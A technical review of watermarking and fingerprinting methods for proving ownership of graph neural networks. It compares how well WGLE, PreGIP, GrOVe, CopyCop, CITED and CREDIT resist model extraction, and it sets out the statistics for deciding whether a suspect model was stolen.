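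The rescaling takes the logarithm of each label's probability, subtracts the average over all labels and divides by the standard deviation. This undoes the softmax, except for a shift and a change of scale, so the owner can use values close to the model's internal scores without seeing the scores themselves.

The method needs at least three labels. With two, the rescaled prediction can only be one vector or its opposite, so the first cosine is 1 if the nodes have the same label and −1 otherwise. The owner could then change a bit only by changing a label. The graphs in WGLE's tests have between four and fifteen classes, but a bank's model that labels accounts "legitimate" or "fraudulent" could not carry this watermark.

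The owner writes on only a few edges. In a graph with labels, the candidates are edges between nodes with different labels. These are rare in homophilic graphs, so changing them should disturb few other predictions. Among the candidates, the owner picks those with an LDDE closest to zero, which need the smallest push. The owner then fine-tunes the finished model on

L = L_task + L_mark

The first part is the usual loss on the true labels. The second is a binary cross-entropy, which is large when the LDDEs of the chosen edges have the wrong signs. Training stops once the owner can read the message back.

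### A four-bit message

Suppose the owner of a model with three labels wants to embed the bits 1001 in four edges. Edge 1 joins a paper with predicted probabilities (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) to one with (0.2, 0.6, 0.2). Taking logarithms and subtracting each paper's average gives (0.83, 0.14, −0.96) and (−0.37, 0.73, −0.37), whose cosine similarity is 0.13. Dividing by the standard deviation does not change the cosine. If the papers' features have a similarity of 0.20, the LDDE is −0.07, so the edge encodes a 0 instead of the 1 the owner wants.

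Fine-tuning moves the second paper's prediction to (0.2, 0.65, 0.15). The cosine rises to 0.31 and the LDDE to +0.11, so the edge now reads 1. Both papers keep their labels. The four edges might change as follows:

| Edge | Feature similarity | Prediction similarity before | LDDE before | Wanted bit | Prediction similarity after | LDDE after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.13 | −0.07 | 1 | 0.31 | +0.11 |
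| 2 | 0.15 | 0.19 | +0.04 | 0 | 0.08 | −0.07 |
| 3 | 0.30 | 0.27 | −0.03 | 0 | 0.22 | −0.08 |
| 4 | 0.10 | 0.16 | +0.06 | 1 | 0.20 | +0.10 |

Before training, the edges give the bits 0101, which match the message in two of four places, as expected by chance. Training flips the first two edges and pushes the other two further from zero.

To test a suspect model, the verifier sends it the graph that contains the chosen edges, computes the four LDDEs from the returned probabilities and reads their signs. The verifier needs the probabilities of all labels, but not the model's weights. A thief can therefore make the message unreadable by returning only the top label, which does not reduce accuracy for honest users. Rounding the probabilities to two bits would also interfere with the test, because it turns small ones into zeros, which have no logarithm.

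The messages in WGLE's experiments are 200 bits long, and the verifier claims a match if at least 75% of the bits agree. If the owner drew the message at random, an unrelated model matches each bit with a probability of one half, whatever the signs of its own edges. The share of matching bits then has a standard deviation of 1/(2√200) = 0.035, so the threshold is seven standard deviations above one half and the chance of a false match is about 8 × 10⁻¹³. (The paper gives the measured spread as 0.35, evidently a misprint for 0.035.) A 20-bit message would be much weaker evidence, because an unrelated model matches 15 or more bits about 2% of the time. But longer messages degrade the marked model more. On Cora, its loss on test nodes rose from 1.80 with 20 bits to 4.17 with 200 when the owner used the training graph to carry the message.

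An owner with 1,000 customers can give each copy a different message on the same edges. One set of answers from the suspect is then enough to check all 1,000 messages, and the chance of a false match is still below one in a billion. *WGLE* calls this a single query, which makes the check sound a little smaller than it is, because the query can be a graph with the 19,717 nodes of PubMed. If the service charges per node, testing a few sets of 50 trigger nodes is much cheaper, but WGLE becomes cheaper at about 400 copies.

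### Three ways to get a graph for the message

The choice of graph depends on what data the owner has, and *WGLE* describes three settings:

- In Setting I, the owner writes the message on edges of the training graph itself.
- In Setting II, the training graph is too small, so the owner generates a second graph. It borrows its edges from PubMed and starts with random features, which the owner adjusts until the LDDEs are close to zero. The real training graph still keeps the model accurate during fine-tuning.
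- In Setting III, the owner has the model but no training data, like a platform that distributes someone else's model. The message goes on a generated graph, as in Setting II. A further random graph replaces the training data, and the marked model learns to agree with the original on it. After each step, the features of this graph change to maximise the disagreement between the two models, much as in Zhuang and colleagues' data-free attack.

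The experiments used 100 marked and 100 unrelated models. Before any attack, every model was identified correctly in all three settings. The table shows accuracy on ordinary nodes in percent and the accuracy loss in percentage points, where a negative number is a gain.

| Graph | Network | Accuracy without the mark | Lost in Setting I | Lost in Setting II | Lost in Setting III |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
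| Cora | GCNv2 | 73.2 | 5.8 | 0.3 | 0.0 |
| DBLP | SSG | 72.0 | 2.0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Photo | GraphSAGE | 88.0 | 3.0 | 1.5 | 1.9 |
| Computers | ARMA | 82.8 | 2.0 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| CoauthorCS | GEN | 90.0 | −0.5 | −0.6 | −0.7 |
| CoauthorPhysics | Graph Transformer | 92.8 | 0.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Cora is the worst affected in Setting I because it has few suitable edges. About 19% of its 5,278 edges join nodes with different labels, and a training graph with 70% of the nodes keeps roughly half of these, or 490. A 200-bit message uses two fifths of them, including many whose LDDE is not close to zero. The same calculation gives over 25,000 suitable edges for Computers. However, each graph was paired with only one network, so we cannot separate the effect of the graph from that of the network using this table.

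A thief who has the weights can try to remove the message by further training. After 200 epochs of fine-tuning, Settings II and III still identified every model correctly. Setting I did as well on four graphs and almost as well on Cora, but on DBLP it recognised only about one marked model in six. On CoauthorCS, pruning 70% of the weights made almost every marked model unrecognisable in all three settings. Pruning that heavily also ruins the model, since accuracy in Setting I had already dropped from about 90% to about 60% when 60% of the weights were removed. A thief can also write a second message over the first, but this left at least 82% of the original bits intact in Setting I and 98% in the other two.

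Settings II and III resist fine-tuning better because the generated graph is largely unrelated to the real data, so further training on real nodes hardly affects the model's answers on that graph. But this separation also makes them vulnerable to model extraction, because a thief who queries only real nodes never collects the answers that contain the message. *WGLE* acknowledges that only Setting I resists this attack.

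### How much of the message a stolen copy keeps

The attacker in the extraction test had 80% of the training graph's nodes and all edges between them, but no labels. They collected the defended model's probabilities for these nodes and trained a surrogate to reproduce them. The table gives the percentage of the 200 bits that matched in Setting I.

| Graph | Defended model | GraphSAGE surrogate | SSG surrogate |
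|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 99.1 | 87.2 | 87.6 |
| DBLP | 98.6 | 89.8 | 97.1 |
| Photo | 97.4 | 88.8 | 85.1 |
| Computers | 87.6 | 68.2 | 68.6 |
| CoauthorCS | 100.0 | 89.5 | 89.4 |
| CoauthorPhysics | 99.0 | 92.2 | 88.8 |

On five graphs, the test recognised every surrogate. On Computers it missed nearly all of them, but the message was already incomplete in the defended model. The threshold is also stricter than it needs to be. An unrelated model would match 68.2% of 200 random bits only about once in eight million tries, so an owner who had set the threshold at 65% in advance could have recognised a typical surrogate on Computers too.

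These are good results, but the test conditions favored the owner. The attacker had 80% of the nodes, and therefore both ends of about 0.8² = 64% of the message's edges. If the surrogate reproduced those bits and guessed the rest, it would match 64% + 18% = 82% of the message. An attacker with a quarter of the nodes would have only about 6% of the edges. WGLE's tests also do not include an attacker with a separate graph from the same domain.

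A thief could also train on the top labels instead of the probabilities, as in Attack-0. WGLE is designed to change the probabilities but not the labels, so the labels alone should carry little of the message. This simple attack is untested against WGLE, and it could well remove the watermark.

Setting I also has a practical drawback. To check a suspect model, the owner queries it with the training graph, including all its features and edges. The query looks ordinary, but it gives the owner's data to the suspected thief.

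### Marking which features matter

The second design puts the watermark in the explanation of the model's predictions, a list of weights showing how strongly each feature is related to them. The idea comes from EaaW, a method for images and text. When *WGLE* applied EaaW directly to graphs, accuracy on Cora fell by almost 13 points, and on DBLP the method identified models little better than chance. *Watermarking Graph Neural Networks via Explanations for Ownership Protection*, by Downer, Wang and Wang, develops a version for graph models.

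The owner first picks several secret subgraphs, four in the standard setup, and computes an explanation for each. For every feature, a Gaussian kernel compares all pairs of nodes in the subgraph:

K(i, j) = exp( −(xᵢ − xⱼ)² / 2σ² )

This is 1 if the two nodes have the same value for the feature, and it approaches 0 as the values move apart. The constant σ sets how quickly. Another kernel compares the predicted probabilities of the same pairs. After centring and normalising these tables, a ridge regression finds the weights that best rebuild the table of predictions from the tables of features:

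e = (KᵀK + λI)⁻¹ Kᵀℓ

Each column of K is now one feature's table written out as a list, ℓ is the table of predictions in the same form, and λ keeps the weights small. A feature gets a positive weight if, after allowing for the other features, nodes with similar values for it tend to get similar predictions, and a negative weight if they tend to get different ones.

Next, the owner picks some features and a secret sign wⱼ, either +1 or −1, for each. The same signs apply in all the subgraphs. Training minimises

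L = L_task + r Σᵢ Σⱼ max(0, ε − wⱼeᵢⱼ)

where i runs over the subgraphs, j over the chosen features, and r sets the importance of the mark. With ε = 0.01 and a wanted sign of +1, a weight of −0.03 adds 0.04 to the loss, while a weight of 0.02 adds nothing. The model can satisfy these terms by adjusting its probabilities, with no need to mislabel any node.

To verify the mark, the owner counts the features whose weights have the same sign in all the secret subgraphs and tests whether that many could match by chance. If signs were coin flips, four subgraphs would agree on a feature with probability 2 · (1/2)⁴ = 1/8. PubMed has 500 features, so about 62 would agree by chance, with a standard deviation of 7.4. If the owner has aligned 50 features and the other 450 agree at the chance rate, the total is about 106. This is 5.9 standard deviations above the number expected by chance, and a count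 at least that high would occur by chance with probability of roughly 2 × 10⁻⁹.

A word that identifies a topic is likely to have the same sign everywhere, even in an unmarked model, so real signs don't behave like independent coin flips. Downer and colleagues therefore estimate the chance level from the suspect model itself, by drawing many groups of random subgraphs and measuring how often the signs within each group agree. The mean and standard deviation across these groups replace the 62 and 7.4. The verifier needs probabilities to compute the explanations, so this test also can't be run on a service that returns only labels.

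The tests covered graphs including PubMed, Photo and CoauthorCS. The main results table appears to have its headings for marked and unmarked models swapped. As printed, it shows the watermark improving accuracy on PubMed by about five points. But a later table gives the accuracy of models with four marked subgraphs, and its numbers match the column headed as unmarked. If the headings are swapped, the watermark lowers accuracy by up to about five points, with the largest drop on PubMed.

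Downer and colleagues found that the mark withstood fine-tuning and pruning. They also prove that locating the secret subgraphs is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case efficiently, even for someone who knows how the watermark works. But a thief can remove the mark without locating the subgraphs, by distillation, which trains a new model on the old one's outputs. The mark survived distillation only when the logits, the scores before the softmax, were perturbed. Model extraction is distillation through a paid service, so without this perturbation the watermark protects an owner against leaked weights but not against customers who train a copy on the model's outputs.

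### Marking an encoder before it has a task

Some owners sell an encoder instead of a finished classifier. The encoder turns a graph into an embedding, and customers train their own small classifiers on top. The owner cannot use trigger labels because the labels don't exist yet. *PreGIP* (Dai, Lin and Wang, 2024) puts the watermark in the distances between embeddings.

The owner generates 20 pairs of random graphs. The two graphs in a pair differ in size by 15 nodes, and an unmarked encoder should give them different embeddings. While pretraining the encoder on real graphs, the owner adds a loss for each pair:

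‖hₐ − h_b‖² + Σ max(0, m − ‖h − hᵢ‖²)

The first term pulls the pair's embeddings hₐ and h_b together. In the second term, h is either of the two, hᵢ is the embedding of a real graph, and the sum runs over both members of the pair and a sample of real graphs. The second term keeps the random graphs at a squared distance of at least m from the real ones, with m = 1 in the experiments. Without it, the encoder could satisfy the first term by giving every graph the same embedding, which would make the encoder useless.

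Any reasonable classifier gives two embeddings the same label if they are close enough. Dai and colleagues prove that the labels must match when the distance between the embeddings is below s/(2P), where s is the gap between the top two scores for one graph and P is the product of the norms of the classifier's weight matrices. With a gap of 2 and a single matrix of norm 4, a distance below 0.25 is enough. To check a suspect model, the owner sends it the pairs and counts how many get matching labels. The owner needs only the labels the model returns, which may be for a task unknown to the owner.

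Customers usually fine-tune the encoder as well, which can move the embeddings apart. At each training step, the owner therefore finds the small change to the weights that damages the mark most and trains the encoder to keep the mark after that change. On three datasets of proteins and molecules, the share of matching pairs was 47 to 80 points higher for stolen models than for unrelated ones when the encoder stayed fixed, and 28 to 56 points higher after fine-tuning. Accuracy was at most 0.7 points lower than with the unmarked encoder.

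All these classifiers label whole graphs, mostly with one of two labels, and Dai and colleagues did not test node classifiers. The proof carries over if h is a node's embedding instead of a graph's. More labels should help, because an unrelated classifier with seven equally common labels gives a pair the same label one time in seven, compared with one time in two for two labels. It is not yet known whether the mark would survive while a customer trains the encoder to separate nodes. The mark does not transfer reliably to an extracted encoder. Nandakumar and Chakrabarti (2026) found in *COPYCOP* that, for such encoders, the chance of ranking a stolen model above an unrelated one averaged between 65% and 85%, depending on the network.

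### Choosing between these methods and triggers

| Method | Message | What the suspect must return | Extra work in training | Accuracy lost (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature-pattern trigger | Yes or no | Labels | Seconds | Under 1 in its inventors' tests, 3.3 in the benchmark |
| WGLE, Setting I | 200 bits | All probabilities | 2 to 21 seconds of fine-tuning | 2.1 on average |
| WGLE, Settings II and III | 200 bits | All probabilities | 2 to 18 seconds of fine-tuning | 0.3 on average |
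| Explanation watermark | Yes or no | All probabilities | A regression per secret subgraph at each step | Up to about 5 |
| PreGIP | Yes or no | Labels | A search for the worst weight change at each step | Under 1, for whole graphs |

Training time should rarely determine the choice of method. *WGLE* reports that its method takes half as long as a feature-pattern trigger, but this leaves out the time to train the original model, a step the trigger method does not need. An owner who marks many copies of one model does save time. The explanation watermark could require a lot of computation on graphs with many features, because the regression as written involves a matrix with one row and one column per feature. For CoauthorCS, which has 6,805 features, the matrix has about 46 million entries.

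The best reason to give up triggers is that they can harm customers. On the six graphs where the feature pattern redirected at least 83% of nodes, the same pattern redirected fewer than 5% in WGLE's models, about as many as in unmarked models. A criminal who obtains a leaked WGLE message therefore has no obvious way to control a prediction with it.

WGLE and the explanation watermark stop working when a suspect hides the scores, whereas a trigger can still be tested. An owner who mainly fears a leak of the weights, and expects to find the model behind a service that returns probabilities, can use WGLE's Setting II with little loss of accuracy. Setting I is the only method here with good results against extraction on node classifiers, provided that the task has at least three labels and the thief trains on probabilities from much of the same graph.

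## Deciding whether a suspect model was stolen

An ownership check produces a score, such as 12 matches on 50 triggers. To decide whether the model was stolen, the verifier starts from the null hypothesis that the suspect trained it independently and computes the p-value, the probability that an independently trained model would score at least as high. The verifier accuses the suspect only if the p-value is below a limit chosen beforehand. This limit is the rate of false accusations the verifier accepts, so at 1%, about one in a hundred innocent suspects would be accused.

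### Matches by chance

The calculation is simplest for a random trigger graph, where the owner draws a random label for each node. With C classes, an unrelated model matches each label with probability 1/C. The chance of at least k matches on n triggers then follows the binomial distribution:

P = Σ (n choose i) · (1/C)ⁱ · (1 − 1/C)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed from i = k to n

For 50 triggers on Cora, which has seven classes, the term for exactly 25 matches is 1.26 × 10¹⁴ · (1/7)²⁵ · (6/7)²⁵ = 2.0 × 10⁻⁹. Adding the terms for 26 to 50 matches gives 2.4 × 10⁻⁹, or about one in 400 million. On PubMed, which has only three classes, the probability of at least 25 matches is 1.1%.

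| Graph | Classes | Average matches by chance, out of 50 | Chance of 25 or more | Matches needed for a p-value below 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PubMed | 3 | 16.7 | 1.1% | 26 |
| Cora | 7 | 7.1 | 2.4 × 10⁻⁹ | 14 |
| Computers | 10 | 5.0 | 1.0 × 10⁻¹² | 11 |

A verification rate therefore means little without the number of classes and triggers. Suppose a surrogate on a ten-class graph such as Computers passes 14.7% of the checks, compared with the 10% expected by chance. With 50 triggers, this is about 7 matches, and it is weak evidence of a watermark because an unrelated model would get 7 or more in 23% of cases. With 500 triggers, the same rate would be 3.5 standard deviations above chance and much stronger evidence, although models learn large trigger graphs less reliably.

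These probabilities are averages over all the label lists the owner could have drawn, and they are correct if the owner draws the labels uniformly and only once. For the one list in use, however, they can be far too low. Connected trigger nodes share messages, so a model tends to give them similar labels, and models also favour some classes when an input resembles nothing in the training data. Suppose that unrelated Cora models assign all 50 trigger nodes to the most common topic, so that the 50 checks provide little more evidence than one. If that topic appears 14 times in the owner's list, every one of these models scores 28%, a score with a probability below 1% according to the table.

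An owner can also cause this problem by accident. Connected triggers are hard to learn, so an owner may try several and keep the one with the highest verification rate. The model probably learned that trigger best because it already tended to predict some of the trigger's labels, and unrelated models may tend to predict them too.

The formula does not apply to a feature pattern with one target label. Unmarked models usually recognise the real topic of the altered papers, so on Cora they give the target label far less often than one time in seven. A suspect that favours the target label for other reasons could give it much more often.

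### Comparing the suspect with models that were not stolen

The owner can avoid these assumptions by training control models without the watermark and running the same check on them. Xu and colleagues trained ten marked and ten clean models for each combination of graph and network, and compared the two groups with Welch's t-test, which allows the groups to have different variances:

t = (ᾱ − β̄) / √(s²_α/10 + s²_β/10)

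Here ᾱ and β̄ are the mean verification rates of the marked and clean models, and s²_α and s²_β are the variances. For GCNs on Cora, the means are 97.56% and 2.81% and the variances are 5.91 and 5.48. This gives t = 94.75/√1.139 = 88.8, far above the critical value of 2.11 for a 5% significance level. The smallest t among the six combinations was 53.5.

The test establishes that marked models as a group behave differently from clean ones. A verifier has a different problem, because there is only one suspect and it may be a surrogate, which is in neither group. For this decision, Xu and colleagues set thresholds for the verification rate:

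| Network | Threshold on Cora | Threshold on CiteSeer |
|---|---|---|
| GCN | 50% | 53% |
| GAT | 51% | 48% |
| GraphSAGE | 48% | 49.5% |

They report that these thresholds keep both false accusations and missed copies below one in 10,000. Ten models per group are too few to measure such rare errors, so the figure depends on the assumption that the verification rates follow a normal distribution. One clean GCN has a recorded rate of 0.17% on Cora, which would be less than one match even if the owner had marked 15% of all Cora's papers. The recorded rates are therefore probably averages over several runs, and may vary less than the rates of single models.

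The thresholds lie roughly halfway between the two groups, which is sensible if the suspect is either the marked model itself or an innocent one, but less so if it is a surrogate that learned only part of the watermark. On Cora, a surrogate with a verification rate of 30% would pass as innocent, although the highest rate among the ten clean GCNs was 6.25%. If the owner assumes that clean models' verification rates are normally distributed, the clean models alone are enough to set a threshold. For one new model and a false-accusation rate of one in 10,000, the threshold is 2.8 + 6.0 · 2.34 · √1.1 = 17.5%, where 6.0 is the critical value of the t distribution for ten clean models.

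A ranking test also avoids assuming that scores are normally distributed. If an innocent suspect is comparable to N controls, the chance that it scores higher than all of them is at most 1/(N + 1). The lowest p-value that ten controls can support is therefore about 9%, and an owner who wants 1% needs 99 controls. The controls must also resemble an honest competitor's model. If the competitor probably used GAT and the same public citation graph, GCNs trained on other data are poor controls.

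### False accusations and forged claims

When an owner tests many services, even a low error rate can lead to false accusations. Suppose one of 100 rivals has stolen the model, and the test has a false-accusation rate of 1% and detects 90% of thefts. Testing all 100 produces an average of 0.9 correct accusations and 0.99 false ones, so about half of the accused are innocent. Such an owner needs a much lower p-value threshold, or other evidence of theft, such as unusual queries from the rival's account.

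A dishonest accuser may also pass off a model's own answers as a secret label list. On Cora, a perfect match on 50 nodes would have a probability of (1/7)⁵⁰ under the binomial calculation, but that calculation assumes the accuser fixed the list before seeing the answers. A more careful forger could also pass a comparison with controls by searching for inputs on which the accused model gives the desired labels and unrelated models do not.

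Registering the secret in advance makes this kind of forgery much harder. The owner puts the triggers, labels, test procedure and threshold into one file, adds a long random number, and computes a cryptographic hash of the file. The hash is a short code that reveals nothing about the contents but changes if the file is altered even slightly. The owner deposits it with a timestamping service before releasing the model. In a dispute, the verifier recomputes the hash from the disclosed file and checks the date. A rival who began searching only after the accused model appeared would have a later date.

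Registration alone does not make a claim valid. A forger could register 50 ordinary Cora papers with their true topics, and any good model would match most of them, which is another reason to run the test on controls. A forger could also register many lists and disclose only the one that fits. On PubMed, the chance that at least one of 100 random lists reaches 25 matches is 66%. To guard against this, the parties can accept only one registration per model or multiply the p-value by the number of lists.

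### Fingerprints that compare embeddings

A fingerprint uses behaviour the model already has, so the owner can create one after the model is on sale. But independently trained models for the same task also behave alike. In Wu and colleagues' experiments, a model trained without querying the target predicted the same class as the target for 79% of Cora's test nodes. A useful fingerprint must therefore use behaviour that a copy inherits and an independent model does not have.

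In GrOVe (Waheed, Duddu and Asokan, 2024), the verifier checks whether the suspect model's embeddings are closer to those of the owner's model than to those of independently trained models. This requires the suspect's service to return embeddings with the same number of dimensions as the owner's.

*CITED* (Shen, Seraj and colleagues, 2026) later tested GrOVe on 15 surrogates (stolen models) and 15 independent models per graph. It measured the AUC, the chance that a test ranks a random stolen model above a random independent one, so 50% is no better than guessing. With GCNII, a deeper variant of the GCN, as the target, GrOVe scored 73% on Cora, 58% on PubMed and 99% on CoauthorPhysics. The paper describes GrOVe's separation as ideal, but the Cora and PubMed scores contradict this.

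GNNFingers, by You, Jiang and colleagues (2024), is one of a family of fingerprinting methods that learn from examples. The owner trains practice copies of the target model, along with unrelated models, and uses both as reference points for judging a suspect. This takes computing time, and how well it works depends on how closely the practice copies resemble real stolen models. A thief who uses a different attack or architecture may produce a copy unlike any of them.

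### Fingerprints that survive a disguise

A thief who serves embeddings from a stolen model can easily disguise them. Rotating all the embeddings by the same angle or multiplying them by five changes the numbers but preserves the information, so customers can still train good classifiers on them. Nandakumar and Chakrabarti designed CopyCop to recognise a copied model even after such changes.

CopyCop looks for stationary points, which are inputs where a small change to one node's features in a certain direction leaves its embedding almost unchanged. Suppose the embedding is a single number, (x − 0.3)² + 1, where x is one of the node's features. At x = 0.3, raising x by 0.01 changes the embedding by only 0.0001. At x = 0.8, the same step changes it by 0.0101. If a thief multiplies all outputs by five, both changes are five times larger, but x = 0.3 is still a stationary point. An independent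 model might compute (x − 0.7)² + 1, and the same step at x = 0.3 would change its output by 0.0079.

The test works as follows:

1. The owner takes a realistic graph and adjusts its features until the target's embedding of one node is nearly stationary in a random direction.
2. The verifier sends this graph to the suspect, then sends it again with the small change, and records how far the embedding moves relative to its length.
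3. The verifier does the same for random graphs, nodes and directions.
4. Each movement from step 2 gets a percentile among the movements from step 3. The average is close to 0 for a copy and around 50 for an independent model.

Between 20 and 40 stationary points are enough. The test also uses an equal number of random points and makes two queries per point, for a total of 80 to 160 graph queries. The verifier can generate new points every time, so a suspect who records one test cannot prepare for the next. The suspect model must return embeddings for graphs that the verifier supplies, which rules out services that handle only one fixed graph. Services that return only labels are also unsuitable, because a tiny change in features rarely changes a label.

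Nandakumar and Chakrabarti tested CopyCop on 14 datasets for node-level and graph-level tasks, including CiteSeer, PubMed and Computers. If a dataset was a single graph, they cut it into the neighbourhoods of random nodes, so the PubMed graphs averaged only six nodes. The tests therefore cover models used for node classification, but not a service that answers queries about one large graph.

The average AUC after model extraction was 100% for GCN targets, 99% for MixHop, 96% for GIN, 91% for GraphSAGE and 89% for ARMA. Some individual results were much lower, such as 64% for GraphSAGE on the citation graph DBLP. The values for most networks are multiples of 1/14 or 1/18, which suggests that each was computed from very few comparisons. A perfect AUC from so few comparisons shows that the ranking worked but cannot establish a false-accusation rate of 1%. The owner still needs independent models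 to choose a threshold.

Rotating the embeddings, scaling them or adding dimensions did not affect CopyCop's decisions. When the thief replaced every number h in the embeddings with eʰ, CopyCop's decision changed in 9% to 40% of comparisons, depending on the network. Rotation and scaling changed GrOVe's decision in 28% to 48% of comparisons for GIN, GraphSAGE and ARMA, but in none for GCN and MixHop.

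Over all 20 disguises, CopyCop has a better average than GrOVe for every network, partly because GrOVe counts as wrong every time in the three that change the number of dimensions. Without those three, GrOVe is more stable for GCN (0.6% of comparisons change, against 4.6% for CopyCop) and MixHop (1.8% against 8.1%), and the two are almost equal for ARMA. CopyCop's clearest advantage is therefore that it works when the thief changes the embedding size, which is easy to do.

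### CopyCop's test of PreGIP

Nandakumar and Chakrabarti also used their collection of stolen models to test PreGIP, a watermark that draws together the embeddings of paired random graphs. They watermarked the targets, extracted surrogates by querying the targets with ordinary graphs, and compared the surrogates with independent models. PreGIP's average AUC was 85% for GCN targets, 81% for MixHop, 77% for GraphSAGE, 76% for ARMA and 65% for GIN.

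As with triggers, the likely cause is that the thief never queried the secret inputs. For GIN targets on CiteSeer, DBLP and the molecule dataset BBBP, the AUC was zero, so every unrelated model looked more like a copy than any surrogate did.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to PreGIP, whose own test counts matching labels. Nandakumar and Chakrabarti instead measured the distance between the embeddings of each secret pair, relative to the distance between random pairs. The choice of score matters, since using cosine similarity lowered the GIN average from 65% to 25%. PreGIP did better than CopyCop in some cases, including GIN on the Amazon dataset (100% against 64%). Still, an owner cannot rely on PreGIP after extraction, because its results depend so strongly on the dataset and network.

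### Fingerprints near the decision boundary

One version of CITED needs only labels, which are all that many services return. It compares the two models' labels on nodes close to the target's decision boundary, where a small change would flip the label. For example, two good models usually agree on a typical biology paper but often disagree on one between biology and chemistry. A suspect model that matches the target on many such borderline papers is therefore more suspicious than one that matches it only on easy papers.

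The owner first selects boundary nodes by how uncertain the target is. The published formula also includes the gap between the two highest scores, but it subtracts the larger from the smaller and applies ReLU, so this term is always zero. As written, the selection depends only on entropy. The owner then adds other nodes using three measures:

- how close a node's embedding is to that of a boundary node with the same label,
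- how similar the two nodes' predicted probabilities are,
- how many of the node's neighbours have a different predicted label.

The chosen nodes and the target's answers form the signature. To test a suspect, the verifier queries it on these nodes and counts the labels that match the signature. The nodes come from the original graph, so the test also works on a service that covers only that graph. If the service returns embeddings, the verifier can instead measure the Wasserstein distance between the suspect's embeddings and the target's, which is the least total movement needed to turn one set into the other.

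With GCNII targets, the AUCs were:

| Graph | CITED, labels | CITED, embeddings | GrOVe, embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 93.9% | 100% | 73.0% |
| CiteSeer | 99.9% | 100% | 79.7% |
| PubMed | 98.5% | 100% | 57.6% |
| Photo | 75.7% | 100% | 92.4% |
| Computers | 85.3% | 100% | 88.3% |
| CoauthorCS | 85.5% | 100% | 90.5% |
| CoauthorPhysics | 85.5% | 100% | 98.5% |

The label test was very good on the three citation graphs and weaker on the others. In about a quarter of comparisons on Photo, an unrelated model matched the signature better than a surrogate did. (The paper's dataset table swaps the statistics of Photo and Computers, so their results may be swapped too.) Three trigger watermarks in the same experiment averaged between 16% and 71%, and were often no better than guessing.

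CITED's perfect results on embeddings apply to a thief who trains a surrogate to reproduce the target's embeddings and then serves the surrogate's embeddings unchanged. Rotating or rescaling those embeddings changes the Wasserstein distance, so the disguises that CopyCop withstands could defeat this version of CITED.

*CITED* also reports a measure of how much room the owner has in choosing a threshold. It takes the smaller of the share of stolen models detected and the share of unrelated models cleared at each possible threshold, then averages over all thresholds. If every stolen model scored above 0.75 and every unrelated one below 0.25, only the thresholds in between would separate the two groups, and the result would be 50%. CITED's label test reached 46% on Cora, while the three watermarks reached 14% to 26%. However, the calculation first rescales the scores of all 30 models together.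 A verifier with a single suspect would need reference models to do this, so CITED still requires controls, although it is much faster than GrOVe at verification.

The paper's mathematical guarantee covers fewer cases than its experiments. It assumes that the surrogate is the target model with a small change to each weight matrix, at most 1/L of the matrix's size for a network with L layers. A leaked model could meet this condition after light fine-tuning. The guarantee doesn't cover a surrogate with a different architecture, because there are no matching weights to compare, and it may not cover one with the same architecture, because that surrogate may have learned very different weights.

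### What CREDIT certifies

In *CREDIT*, Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2026) aim to guarantee limits on both false accusations and missed copies. Their method adds random noise to the target model's embeddings before returning them, so the owner has to change the service. The verifier then estimates the mutual information between the suspect's embeddings and the defended model's, which measures how much one set of values reveals about the other. Mutual information is zero for unrelated values and detects nonlinear relationships as well as linear ones. It is measured here in nats, the natural-logarithm version of bits.

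The noise puts an upper limit on this information, β = nΔ²/(2σ²), where n is the number of inputs, Δ the largest difference between the embeddings of neighbouring inputs, and σ the standard deviation of the noise. The verifier accuses the suspect if the estimate is above the threshold

τ = β · [1 − ρ · exp(−Qβ/(ηdV))]

Q is the number of queries the owner assumes the thief made, d is the embedding size, V is the number of verification inputs, and ρ and η are constants between 0 and 1. The threshold rises with Q because a thief with more answers should have a closer copy.

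According to the certificate, the chance of a false accusation is at most exp(−2Vτ²/C²). The proof sets C = 2(2k + 1) · ln V, where k is the number of nearest neighbours used in the information estimate. The bound on the chance of missing a copy has the same form, with τ replaced by the difference between the surrogate's information and τ. Both bounds shrink as the verifier adds inputs.

Three assumptions matter for an owner:

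- The verification inputs must be independent, and changing one must not affect the embeddings of the others. This is true of separate pictures but not of linked nodes.
- A surrogate's expected information must be above the threshold. The upper limit β does not ensure this, so the owner has to establish it by experiment.
- An independent model must share almost no information with the target. But two models that both label a balanced ten-class dataset perfectly share at least ln 10 = 2.3 nats, even if neither copied the other.

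The guarantee is also weak at the published settings. The experiments used 1,000 verification inputs, and one surrogate shared 2.29 nats with the target, so the threshold must be below 2.29 to catch it. Even with k = 3, the smallest value tested, the certificate then allows a false-accusation rate of exp(−2,000 · 2.29²/96.7²) = 33%. For a threshold of 2 nats and a rate of 1%, the verifier would need about 9,500 inputs, more than three times the number of nodes in Cora.

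In practice the method may do much better than its certificate guarantees. On CIFAR-10 images, its AUC was 100% for all four networks. In one test, the independent model shared only 0.04 to 0.05 nats of information with the target. This is so little that the model may have learned a different task, or the estimate may have missed most of the shared information. *CREDIT* includes experiments on classifying whole graphs, but these measure only the accuracy lost to the noise, so the method is unproven for node classification.

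A thief could try to remove the noise by repeating each query and averaging the answers. With a fixed query budget, ten repetitions per input lowered the surrogate's accuracy from 73% to 17%, because the thief saw only a tenth as many different inputs. This protection would be weaker on a small fixed graph, because once the thief has queried every node, the remaining queries can only be repeats.

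### Integrity fingerprints answer a different question

Some fingerprints check whether a deployed model has been altered since the owner installed it. They use inputs for which the model's answers change after even slight tampering. An ownership fingerprint instead needs inputs for which the answers should stay the same, even in a surrogate with entirely different weights.

In *CREDIT*'s extraction test, MiSentry, an integrity check for image models, had an AUC between 47% and 61% on four networks, which is close to guessing. The only fingerprint in GraphIP-Bench is also a query-based integrity check. Even a perfect score on the defended model would show only that the fingerprint can identify the original, so owners can't use that score to judge how well fingerprints detect stolen graph models.

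### Choosing a fingerprint or a watermark

| Fingerprint | What the suspect must return | Evidence on node classification | AUC after extraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GrOVe | Embeddings of the same size | Seven graphs | 58% to 99% |
| CopyCop | Embeddings for the verifier's graphs | Small neighbourhoods cut from larger graphs | 89% to 100%, averaged by network |
| CITED | Labels for known nodes | Seven graphs | 76% to 99.9% |
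| CITED | Embeddings for known nodes | Seven graphs | 100%, without disguise |
| CREDIT | Embeddings | None | 100%, on images |

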